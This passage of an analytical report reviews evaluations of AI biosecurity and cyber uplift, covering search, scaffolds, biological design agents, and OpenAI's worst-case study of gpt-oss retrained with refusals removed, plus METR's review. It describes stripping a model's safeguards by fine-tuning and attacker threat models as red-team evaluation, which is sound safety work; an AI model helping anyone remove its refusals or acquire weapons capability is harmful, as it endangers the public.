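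They also argue that a model which needs search to give dangerous help probably provides little uplift, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This fits their own test, since they wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. It is less convincing when the answer is spread over several technical papers or the user doesn't know which paper to look for, because a model that finds and explains the papers could then help a novice considerably. Trials in which novices carry out biology tasks on a computer address this more directly than question sets do.

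The experiment also tested only part of retrieval. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models the right passage, so the models didn't have to write queries or choose between results. A model that knows little about a field may search it badly or trust a poor source. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and weren't trained as chatbots or agents. Giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same live search tool would show how much background knowledge helps with writing queries and choosing sources. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would be more useful for models with search access than the test with abstracts implies.

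### Whether search matters less as models learn more

Some evidence suggests that strong models already have most of the published knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. Deep research scored the same 87% without browsing, and browsing added only three points. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which lacked the relevant knowledge, benefited greatly from a single abstract. These results are consistent with search adding less as models learn more.

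The comparison is loose, because the models and tests were different and one group received the right passage without having to search. A high WMDP score also doesn't prove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. To test directly whether gains from search shrink, a developer would have to run several generations of models on the same uncontaminated questions, each with and without browsing.

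The best evidence that search still matters comes from questions about obscure material. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent on ten questions from World-Class Biology, a very hard test written by experienced biologists. These questions depended mainly on thorough literature searches. Some needed a fact that appears in only one publication, and others needed facts from a particular set of papers. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio's virologists also found that the agent gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made information in obscure publications easier to find.

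The same assessment included 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 usually failed, and the agent failed them too. SecureBio found that overall the agent performed at roughly o3's level, except on tasks that benefit from retrieving and analysing several sources. That fits the small gain on ProtocolQA. Search helped when the missing information was in a rarely read paper, but did little for hard troubleshooting.

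The comparison used only ten questions, and SecureBio chose ones that o3 typically got wrong, which favours any other model. The agent also differed from o3 in more than its ability to search. An accident during testing provides a weak check on whether search helped. Partway through the assessment, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio asked in that period. The loss of those searches may explain the drop, but the agent was also spending less time reasoning and had stopped running code.

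The premise is therefore most plausible for widely taught biology and least plausible for rare details. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that strong models often fail to recall rare facts they have stored.

Recent material is a separate case because a model can't have memorised a paper published after its training ended. How much this matters for weapons work depends on whether new papers make the work easier or mostly refine methods that are already well described. The browsing comparisons for deep research don't separate new material from old. Evaluators could test the difference by dividing specialist questions into those whose answers appeared before and after a model's training ended, then running both sets with and without search. A large gain from search on the newer questions alone would mean that a model's score without search becomes a poorer guide to its usefulness the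 longer it stays in use.

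## What scaffolds add to protocol troubleshooting and biological design

Search added little on hard troubleshooting questions, but a scaffold can also run calculations, make a model check its own answer and keep it working for hours. A biologist might describe or photograph a failed experiment and ask a model what went wrong, though no program can check whether the diagnosis is right. A biologist might also let an agent, a model that acts through a scaffold, run the software that designs proteins and DNA. That software returns results and error messages that the agent can respond to.

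### What the troubleshooting tests ask

ProtocolQA, which uses protocols with planted errors, is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024. In the original multiple-choice version, human experts scored 79%, according to *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026). In OpenAI's open-ended version, the median expert scored 42%, and Wallace and colleagues put the 80th percentile at 54%. Different experts took the two versions, but removing the answer options probably explains much of the drop, because it is easier to recognise "the incubation was too short" in a list than to think of it.

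TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from scientists' own methods, focuses more on physical technique. The scientists, all with doctorates, wrote three questions for each method by introducing errors into it. Many of the errors concern steps that people learn by doing, such as breaking up a tissue sample evenly. The scientists submitted more than 100 methods, and OpenAI kept 52 after other experts checked them. Twelve more experts then answered one question per method, and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores as its warning level for models.

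Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, many of which include a laboratory image. Wallace and colleagues used only the 101 questions that need no image, because gpt-oss can't process images. A text-only score therefore doesn't measure whether a model can spot a problem in a photograph of cells.

Experts average about 22% on this test, partly because they must judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit. If a question has five statements and an expert has an independent 75% chance of judging each one correctly, the expert gets all five right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). People with similar skill could therefore score 22% on this test and 79% on multiple-choice ProtocolQA. It is more useful to compare a model with experts on the same test, or the same model with and without a scaffold.

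### Troubleshooting with and without tools

*EMBL AI Librarian* contains one of the few comparisons of this kind. The paper evaluates GPT-5.4 on four LAB-Bench tests and an open-ended literature test, with and without the Librarian, a literature-search scaffold from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. In the scaffold, a language model turns a question into up to seven searches of Europe PMC, a large database of biology papers. The same model then selects relevant sentences and passes them, with their sources, to the model that answers the question.

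| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | With the Librarian | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions answered only in the full text of a paper | 17.6% | 78.9% | +61.3 |
| Working with DNA and protein sequences | 52.5% | 63.8% | +11.3 |
| Troubleshooting (ProtocolQA, multiple choice) | 69.4% | 73.1% | +3.7 |
| Planning molecular cloning | 42.4% | 45.5% | +3.1 |
| Looking up records in databases | 37.5% | 36.2% | −1.3 |

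The troubleshooting gain is about four percentage points, well within the margin of error for a test of this size. The question sets also differed slightly, since the model alone was tested on all of LAB-Bench and the model with the Librarian on only the public part, about 80% of it.

The gain, if real, seems to come from the retrieved sentences leading GPT-5.4 to answer more often, rather than from better diagnosis. The tests let models decline to answer. GPT-5.4 alone answered 93.5% of the ProtocolQA questions and was right on 74.3% of those. With the Librarian it answered 99.1% and was right on 73.8%. If the model alone had answered as many questions at its usual accuracy, it would have scored about 74%, slightly more than it did with the tool. An instruction to always give a best guess might therefore have worked as well as the Librarian. The older GPT-4o declined more often with the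 Librarian, and its ProtocolQA score fell from 52.8% to 51.9%.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, tested several leading models with and without web search and code execution. Tools helped substantially with finding information in papers, patents and clinical trials. They also helped with sequence work and cloning design, probably because the models could run code on thousands of DNA letters instead of processing them unaided. Laurent and colleagues don't list troubleshooting among the tasks with large gains. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a similarly large gain on literature questions, although in that experiment the search tool already held every paper the questions came from.

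Another simple scaffold has a model answer a question several times and takes the most common answer. This works when errors are random. Three independent attempts that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time. Wallace and colleagues found that additional attempts brought no improvement on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, apparently because the model made the same mistakes each time.

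### Choosing the next experiment

Finding a planted error is easier than deciding what to do next in a real project, where no one has pointed out which evidence matters. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests that decision. Their company, Gamow Labs, has no connection with FutureHouse's older LAB-Bench.

The test has 20 tasks built from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records the laboratory had when it faced a decision, and must choose the next step. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents met between 18% and 30%.

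The agents were better at interpreting old experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, compared with 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. All five agents missed the same 182 of the 406 criteria, so combining their answers would help less than one would expect from their separate scores. Repeated attempts similarly failed to help in Wallace and colleagues' experiment.

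Every agent ran once per task in its own developer's harness, so the scores measure how well models perform with a scaffold, not how much the scaffold contributed. A low score may partly reflect reasonable disagreement, because the laboratory's decision was not necessarily the only good one. The published results don't include scores for human scientists, which would show how often experts disagree with the answer key. Gamow Labs sells this kind of data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models fail these tasks but could learn to do them.

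In a small follow-up relevant to scaffolds, Reilly and colleagues selected five important decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. The hints directed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer, and it then got all five decisions right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. Adding "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" raised Astra's score on that task from 20% to 75%.

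Astra attempted each task only once with a hint, but luck is unlikely to explain the result. Even with a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without help, it would get all five right only about 3% of the time. It is less certain how well the result applies elsewhere, because Reilly and colleagues knew the answers when they chose the five decisions and wrote the hints. The hints also varied in how much they helped. In a task about preparing DNA samples, Astra corrected the main decision, but its total score rose only from 35% to 40%.

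This experiment comes close to testing whether tools help only with what a model lacks. The hints changed the decisions without adding any biology, so Astra apparently had the relevant knowledge and evidence but didn't apply them without a reminder.

### Whether a scaffold could supply the hints

Some of the hints would be easy to build into a scaffold. The advice to start with the experiment that separates causes from incidental factors applies to many projects, so software could add it to every request. In the DNA-preparation task, the agents chose the sample whose measurement peaked at a longer fragment length and ignored signs of uncut DNA elsewhere in the same measurement. A scaffold could store advice to look at the whole measurement and show it whenever a model analyses that type of data.

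Choosing the right reminder for a new problem is much harder. Reilly and colleagues could write a useful one because they knew which decision the agents had got wrong. A scaffold would have to choose from a long list of general advice, and a model given 50 reminders might overlook the important one. That choice may take the same judgement that the agents lacked.

A fair test would have experienced biologists write a checklist before they saw the tasks. Evaluators would run the same model several times on each task with no checklist, with the biologists' checklist, and with an equally long list of irrelevant advice. If the biologists' checklist alone produced most of the improvement that the hints did, scaffolds could add much more to laboratory decisions than search has. If it produced little, the improvement from the hints depended on someone already knowing the answer.

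Extra information can be useless if it doesn't address the actual problem. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, studied agents that run biological software in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). Increasingly detailed biological instructions helped the agents on some tasks, but many models appeared to do worse with them on one task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added details had little to do with the errors the agents were making. This fits with the LabBench result, where each hint addressed a particular mistake.

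### Agents that run biological design software

Lee and colleagues tested seven models in two stages. In the first, the agents had web access and had to choose suitable software for a job. Many scored around 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out which function it needed. The two sets contained different questions, so the added context may not explain the whole drop.

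In the second stage, the agents worked with one of two programs, one that predicted the effects of mutations and one that designed proteins. They had to find their way around the program's files, work out what data it needed and run it. Agents often completed these tasks, but most couldn't do so every time. Many failures came from mishandled data or trouble working without supervision. Closed models often declined tasks that involved viral proteins, which also limited what the study could measure.

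Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, divided a protein-design project into one planning task and eight practical ones. They gave 15 models ten attempts at each task, and seven models refused every task. The two best, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, always found the right protein structure, prepared the file and chose suitable software. They did much worse at deciding how to change the protein, averaging 0.20 and 0.30 out of 1.

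Multiplying the success rates for the eight practical tasks gives a rough estimate of how often a model would complete them all. For Gemini 3 Pro, the estimate is 2.7%. The model had a 30% success rate on each of two biological tasks, deciding which parts of the protein must stay the same and deciding what to change. If it had completed both perfectly, the estimate would rise to 30%, compared with only 9% if it had instead been perfect at running the design program and ranking the results. Biological judgement was therefore a larger obstacle than software skills.

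Some weaker models often stopped before finishing. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, averaged 0.48 on the task that involved running the design program, but 0.96 when Cai and colleagues excluded the attempts in which it had stopped early. The same exclusion raised the average for DeepSeek V3.2, another open-weight model, from 0.29 to 0.97. A scaffold that told these models to continue might recover much of that difference, although nobody tested this. Both models scored zero on design strategy even in the attempts they finished, so continuing would probably have helped them operate the software but not decide what to do with it.

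Eleven human experts tried three of the nine tasks without AI help. They averaged 0.86 at running the design program, matching or beating nearly all the models, but only 0.55 on planning, compared with 0.88 for the two leading models. The experts had one hour to write the plan, which may have limited its detail.

Cai and colleagues supplied the correct answers from earlier tasks and installed the software in advance. In a real project, an early mistake could ruin all the later work, and someone would have to install the software first. The 2.7% estimate is therefore probably too high for a model working alone from start to finish.

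*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of feedback helping an agent with biology. Its tasks include designing DNA fragments that join correctly and programming a liquid-handling robot. Biologists with programming experience had up to five hours per task and averaged between 20% and 33%. Every model scored above the median expert, though frequent refusals make some of the results unreliable. The models did best on tasks with well-documented methods and worst on a task with no published method.

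Liu and colleagues then had an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write instructions for a real robot to join pieces of DNA from a standard commercial kit. When the instructions failed to run, a person pasted the error message back to the model. The model usually fixed the problem on the first attempt, and all three experiments produced the correct DNA. It had done worse in simulation, where it could check its work but didn't always do so. This suggests that a scaffold should require the model to check its work.

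Three successes are too few to establish a high success rate; a true rate of 40% would produce three out of three about 6% of the time. Feedback also wasn't the only difference between the laboratory trial and the simulation, since the model in the trial received photographs and the manufacturer's instructions. The error messages mostly concerned programming details, such as the exact name of a plastic plate. They let the model repair its code but couldn't have shown that the biological plan was wrong.

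### Why novices and experts may both gain

People who study biological risk have often distinguished between chatbots, which make existing knowledge easier for novices to use, and specialised biological models, which help experts design new things. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents blur this distinction. An agent can run a specialised model for someone who doesn't know how to use it. It can also run the model many more times for an expert, who can then compare far more designs. They add that agents may help people modify biological models or build new ones.

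The human results in ABC-Bench and ABLE support part of this argument. An expert in biology can be new to the software. In Cai and colleagues' study, specialists who had already used this kind of design program averaged 0.94 at running it, compared with 0.72 for other qualified researchers. An agent that handled the programming could help the less experienced group without teaching them any biology.

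The case that agents help complete novices is weaker. In both studies the evaluators set the goal and gave the agent detailed instructions, and a novice might be unable to do either. A novice would also have trouble noticing a poor design strategy, and the agents failed most on strategy. Cai and colleagues call for studies that compare people at several skill levels with and without a language model. Existing evidence shows that agents can do some expert tasks, but not how much they improve what either group can achieve.

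### Where data and physical tests still limit design

A scaffold can help with computational design much as it helps with programming, because a failed command produces an error message and trying again takes little effort. But more attempts don't make the design program's predictions more reliable.

Suppose a company wants a better enzyme for washing powder. An agent generates 1,000 designs, of which 10 would work. A prediction program approves 8 of those 10, but also approves 99 of the 990 that would fail. The company would have to test about 13 of the 107 approved designs in the laboratory for each one that works. If the agent generates 10,000 designs, the company gets ten times as many working enzymes, but it still has to test about 13 designs to find each one.

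With a more accurate program that approved only 20 of the 990 bad designs, the company would need to test just three to four designs for each success. But improving the program usually requires measurements of how real molecules behave. Lee and colleagues expect biological design software to become riskier as it produces useful results in fewer attempts, because users will need to do less filtering and laboratory testing.

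Such measurements can be far more expensive than computing. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. Its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that took decades and about $12 billion to produce. A coding agent could make it cheaper to write and train such a program, but it couldn't replace decades of laboratory measurements.

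Righetti and colleagues think a lack of data may be a strong bottleneck, but they are unsure how often. They note that a narrow but dangerous ability might need only a little data, and that agents could collect useful results now scattered through the appendices of published papers. Companies and governments are also paying for new datasets.

For now, agents have trouble even with data that already exist. Laurent and colleagues found that looking up exact records in scientific databases remained one of the hardest tasks for models with search and code tools. Models performed very poorly when they had to fetch a DNA sequence before working on it. Better database connections could fix this fairly quickly because it is a software problem, whereas missing measurements require more laboratory work.

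### Which gains researchers have measured

The best-supported gains are on tasks where a tool provides something specific the model needs, such as a literature tool that finds the right passage or code that handles long sequences accurately. For troubleshooting, the available comparisons show little or no improvement from search and none from repeated voting. They don't test more elaborate scaffolds, such as one that makes a model list possible causes and look for evidence against each. TroubleshootingBench would suit such a test because its methods aren't online and its questions concentrate on physical technique.

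The hints in LabBench show that a well-chosen reminder can make a large difference to experimental decisions, but every agent in that study already had a scaffold. The studies of design software also include no comparison with a model that lacks a scaffold. Simply removing the scaffold would reveal very little, because a model that can't run programs would score zero on a task that requires running one.

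A more useful comparison would give one group of biologists a chat model that explains what to type and another group an agent that runs the software itself. Both groups would have the same underlying model and the same amount of time to design a harmless protein, and a laboratory would test their designs. If the agent group produced more working designs, the scaffold would have improved biological results. If it produced more designs but no more working ones, the scaffold would have saved time at the computer and given the laboratory more to test.

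## What further training adds

Further training changes a model's parameters, unlike search tools and scaffolds. It can make the model answer more requests, increase its knowledge or skill, or do both. Test scores often mix these effects because a refusal usually scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

### How refusals hide ability

A model's score on a test is the share of questions it answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 30%. Removing its refusals raises the score to 75%, and fine-tuning it on specialist material then raises it to 80%. The final version scores 50 points higher than the first, but 45 of those points come from removing refusals and only five from fine-tuning.

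The 75% figure assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. Models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may also be the hardest. Testing the original version alone would show only that the model could answer between 30% and 90% of the questions correctly.

SecureBio deals with this by also calculating scores from only the questions a model answered. In its April 2026 assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the same test, so it could not have scored above 10% with refusals counted as zero, but it was more accurate than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. Because that corrected score covers less than a tenth of the test, it is weak evidence that Opus 4 was more capable in virology, but the uncorrected score would have been far more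 misleading.

Removing a model's refusals would also add less than its refusal rate suggests if the model already gives partial help when it refuses. On several tasks in ABLE, the protein-design test, GPT-5.5 refused but still supplied part of the solution, sometimes as a supposedly safer alternative. On the planning task, its output included a refusal statement in every run and still earned marks.

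How much refusals matter depends mostly on what the test asks. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, gpt-oss refused only 3–4% of questions on two of Meta's biology proxy tests. It refused OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats every time. Removing refusals should therefore raise scores greatly on openly hazardous questions and almost not at all on harmless proxy questions.

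### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker retrained it.

The researchers imagined an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. To simulate that attacker, they used OpenAI's own training software and its most effective methods, which few real attackers could match. For comparison, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training of the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $4 an hour, that would cost about $8.4 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

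The experiment compared three versions of the larger model:

- the release version, with its refusals in place
- a version with refusals removed and no specialist training
- a version with refusals removed and further training in either biology or cybersecurity, including practice with tools

Wallace and colleagues compared these with o3, with its refusals removed for the biology tests, as a stand-in for what an attacker might extract from a closed model. They also tested three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In OpenAI's own biology tests, o3 and the retrained gpt-oss could browse the web, but these three models could not.

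The decision to release gpt-oss depended on whether retraining could raise its capabilities to the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

### The biology results

Domain training brought gpt-oss above the expert score on one of OpenAI's four tests. The expert figures in the table come from scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience, apart from the approximate figure for the threat questions. "Top-fifth expert" means the 80th percentile.

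| Test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | about 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (top-fifth expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Above the lower figure, below the higher | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42% (median); 54% (top-fifth expert) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
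| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (top-fifth expert) | Below | Below | Above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is best read as a tie. OpenAI's model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, lists o3 as the highest scorer on the same test.

The large gain came on the threat questions, because the release version had refused all of them. Wallace and colleagues did not see substantial refusals on the other three tests in this group, so any improvement on those must have come mainly from browsing or from the training itself.

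The researchers attribute most of the biology gains to refusal removal and the browsing tool. They cite earlier OpenAI work as showing that browsing substantially improves biology scores, but the published comparisons for deep research showed gains of only one to four points. Browsing may have helped gpt-oss more because it knew less to begin with. Without browsing, gpt-oss correctly answered 16.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini, a difference OpenAI attributes to gpt-oss's smaller size. The premise that strong models already hold most published knowledge may therefore be less true of the models that people can download and retrain, which would leave more for search to add.

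Early in the project, Wallace and colleagues noticed that the model fell furthest short of experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, so they added practice material for that skill. The trained model still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. This is the study's clearest sign that domain fine-tuning doesn't quickly give a model whatever experts use to diagnose a failed experiment.

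This kind of work is also hard for newer models. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, 2026) tested nine models on 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published procedures. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the marks, and the other eight earned between 34% and 47%.

SecureBio ran four more tests on gpt-oss, and this time DeepSeek R1 could browse. On average, the retrained gpt-oss versions scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1. SecureBio also questioned the models by hand and set them practical design tasks. Across the whole assessment, it found that the retrained gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

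An attacker could not close the gap by paying for more rounds of majority voting, which left the multiple-choice score flat.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues later described the net new harm from the release as "limited" when they presented the work at a 2026 conference.

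### The halved biology text

In a side experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker could gain by teaching gpt-oss more biology. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the model's original training data and cut several collections of biology text by about half. It had not halved those collections for o4-mini, which performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. If the missing half mattered, o4-mini should have been better at biology, but when the researchers removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models scored about the same.

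They infer that halving the text had little effect, so an attacker might get no quick benefit from putting it back. But biology papers repeat one another so much that a model can lose half of a collection and still be trained on most of the important facts. Removing a subject altogether has a larger effect. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, scored near chance. The o4-mini comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a model would gain from text that developers had removed completely. Wallace and colleagues themselves list further training on such documents as something that might have raised their scores.

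### The cybersecurity results

The same team trained a separate version of gpt-oss for hacking, giving it a command line, standard security software and a web browser. They tested it on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises held out from training and on five cyber ranges. These are simulated computer networks where the model has to chain several steps, such as finding a weakness in one machine and using it to reach another.

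Training raised the score on the professional exercises slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored three percentage points below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain in cybersecurity by noting that the two additions that helped most in biology did not help there. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model never refused a cybersecurity task. Browsing was available, but the trained model did not try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

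The model failed mainly because of general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and rarely because it lacked security knowledge. It waited too long for slow commands, misread tool output, abandoned promising approaches and sometimes guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks before the experiment began.

The team then tried other ways to raise the score. They trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and they had it propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

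Simply trying again helps, but with sharply falling returns. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of solving an exercise at least once in k attempts with this formula:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt adds less to the overall chance of success than the one before. In a hypothetical case where p is 5%, the model needs about 27 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success if α is 1, and about 730 if α is 0.5.

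Based on the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional exercises. A well-resourced group could run that many on its own machines, for instance when searching public code for flaws. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would risk exposing the attacker. The argument about tools depends on software retries taking little effort, which is true, but they are not always safe, and they help less when the errors repeat.

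### Why the result runs against the expected order

The cybersecurity version improved less than the biology version, which is the opposite of what we would expect if weapons work gained less from tools and fine-tuning than software work does. This comparison is unusually useful because the model, the research team and the assumed attacker were the same in both fields. Most other comparisons set a biology result from one study against a software result from another.

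Much of the difference, however, comes from refusals. The release version refused the threat questions but answered the hacking exercises, so removing refusals could raise only the biology score. A user who wants forbidden answers does benefit from that gain, but it doesn't show that tools or training improve biology scores more than hacking scores. The remaining gains are on the other biology tests, where the trained model still trailed o3 on both tests of fault-finding.

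The starting points were unequal too. The original gpt-oss could already use a browser and write code, and its training had included many programming tasks. The cybersecurity comparison therefore measured what extra training added to a model that already had tools and extensive training with them, not what the tools themselves added. A model without a command line would fail nearly every exercise, so the scaffold may account for almost all of the score without contributing to the difference between scores before and after the extra training.

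The researchers also blocked websites with solutions to the exercises, which removed most of what a search could easily find. More useful material remained available online for biology, even though they blocked some sites there too.

The cyber ranges were so hard that they did not show progress. A model that completed half of a simulated attack before training and nine-tenths of it afterwards would have scored zero both times. The biology tests did not have this problem once the model stopped refusing.

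The experiment compared written biology tasks, which depended on knowledge, with agentic software work. None of the biology tests involved a laboratory, so the experiment left out the physical work on which the claim about weapons mainly depends.

The pattern does fit one premise of that argument, that tools help only with what a model lacks. In biology, gpt-oss refused some requests and lacked some information, and the additions addressed both problems. In cybersecurity, it gave up too early and managed its time poorly, and neither a browser nor a few hundred practice exercises fixed that. The result is evidence against a general rule that software gains more from every addition. It doesn't show which field would gain more from a scaffold built to fix the failures that Wallace and colleagues observed.

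### What a stronger attempt might have found

Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the worst case, but they list several reasons their figures may be too low. Their specialist training sets were small and patchy. The cybersecurity set had 264 exercises, many of them on cryptography and none based on a newly discovered flaw in real software. Their scaffolds were also basic, offering little beyond a browser or a command line. Other researchers have had better results from systems that track progress and assign parts of a job to separate agents.

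They also did no further training on large amounts of biology text. This could matter because many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, and the training they used mainly improves reasoning.

Wallace and colleagues compared a retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which they did not retrain, and in most of the tests they gave only gpt-oss a browser. The rivals would probably have scored higher with the same retraining and browser access. This supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. It also means that the most dangerous open-weight model available in August 2025 was probably more capable than any of the rivals' scores suggests.

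A developer who assesses only the risk a new model adds beyond existing models can approve a long series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, until the best freely available model is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method before the release. One of them was METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days with data it could obtain. METR saw an early draft, a description of the training data and records from a trial run on o4-mini. It judged the method but took no position on whether OpenAI should release the model.

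METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR counts eight. METR considers one of the urgent recommendations only partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA was therefore close to being the only result that kept o3 below High, and an error in it could have changed the classification. An earlier version of the test had in fact overstated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also added training material closer to ProtocolQA and created TroubleshootingBench as a second check.

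OpenAI only partly followed the urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It said it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them.

The missing thresholds limit what the study can prove. Wallace and colleagues report that the trained model scored below experts on fault-finding, and OpenAI concluded that the model was below High. But nobody outside the company can tell whether a ProtocolQA score above the median expert's 42% would have reversed that conclusion, or whether the model would have needed 54% or high scores on several tests at once.

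METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's statement before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions but did remove, at OpenAI's request, a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

Counting the other reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It gave reasons for declining three that the reviewers had called urgent:

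- One was to let the model make several attempts and keep the best on every test. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little from the rest.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk assessment because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same warning.
- The last was to measure how far open models could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals. OpenAI replied that closed models already answer almost all of the harmless substitute questions, so the measurement would reveal little about truly malicious tasks.

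The reply on refusals is correct about the tests, but as the reviewers noticed, the comparison with o3 leaves out how refusals affect a model's usefulness to an attacker. An open model that is slightly worse than o3 can still be more useful to an attacker if o3's public version refuses the request and the open model doesn't. Measuring this would require hazardous questions, which outside researchers can't easily use or publish.

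### Specialist training on newer open models

OpenAI's study assumes an attacker who trains the model for harm. METR describes another route, which the study did not cover, in which a biology start-up retrains an open model extensively for its own work and then publishes it. Several 2026 studies of ordinary biology show what such training can add, but none repeats OpenAI's experiment with questions about threats.

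In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) turned about 78,000 research articles into 345,000 practice questions with checkable answers. They used questions from this set to train an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its performance on biology benchmarks rose by 9.12%, and the trained model is free to download.

Hsu and colleagues argue that AI has lagged in biology partly because biologists have few practice problems that a computer can mark, while programmers and mathematicians have large collections. The existing biology sets also cover the wrong subjects. Computational biology features in 45% of recent papers in their sample but in under 1% of the biology questions in one set drawn from textbooks. If they are right, the gap with mathematics and programming could narrow as people write more biology problems. But a model still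 can't learn from questions taken from papers whether an experiment would work in a particular laboratory.

Specialist training can also make a model narrower. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 small models on tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. In one DNA task, a model learned to predict how a genetic change leads to disease. As it repeated the same training examples, its accuracy on familiar biological pathways rose steadily from about 68% to 90%. On pathways it had never seen, accuracy peaked early at about 73%, then fell back to 68%. An evaluator who tested only familiar pathways would have missed this decline.

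Fesser and colleagues argue that this problem is worse in biology than in mathematics or code, where a new problem often has the same underlying structure as an old one. In biology, a new disease or species may work by a different mechanism. They have not tested this comparison, since they trained no models on mathematics or code. If they are right, the same amount of specialist training would help less with new problems in biology than in software.

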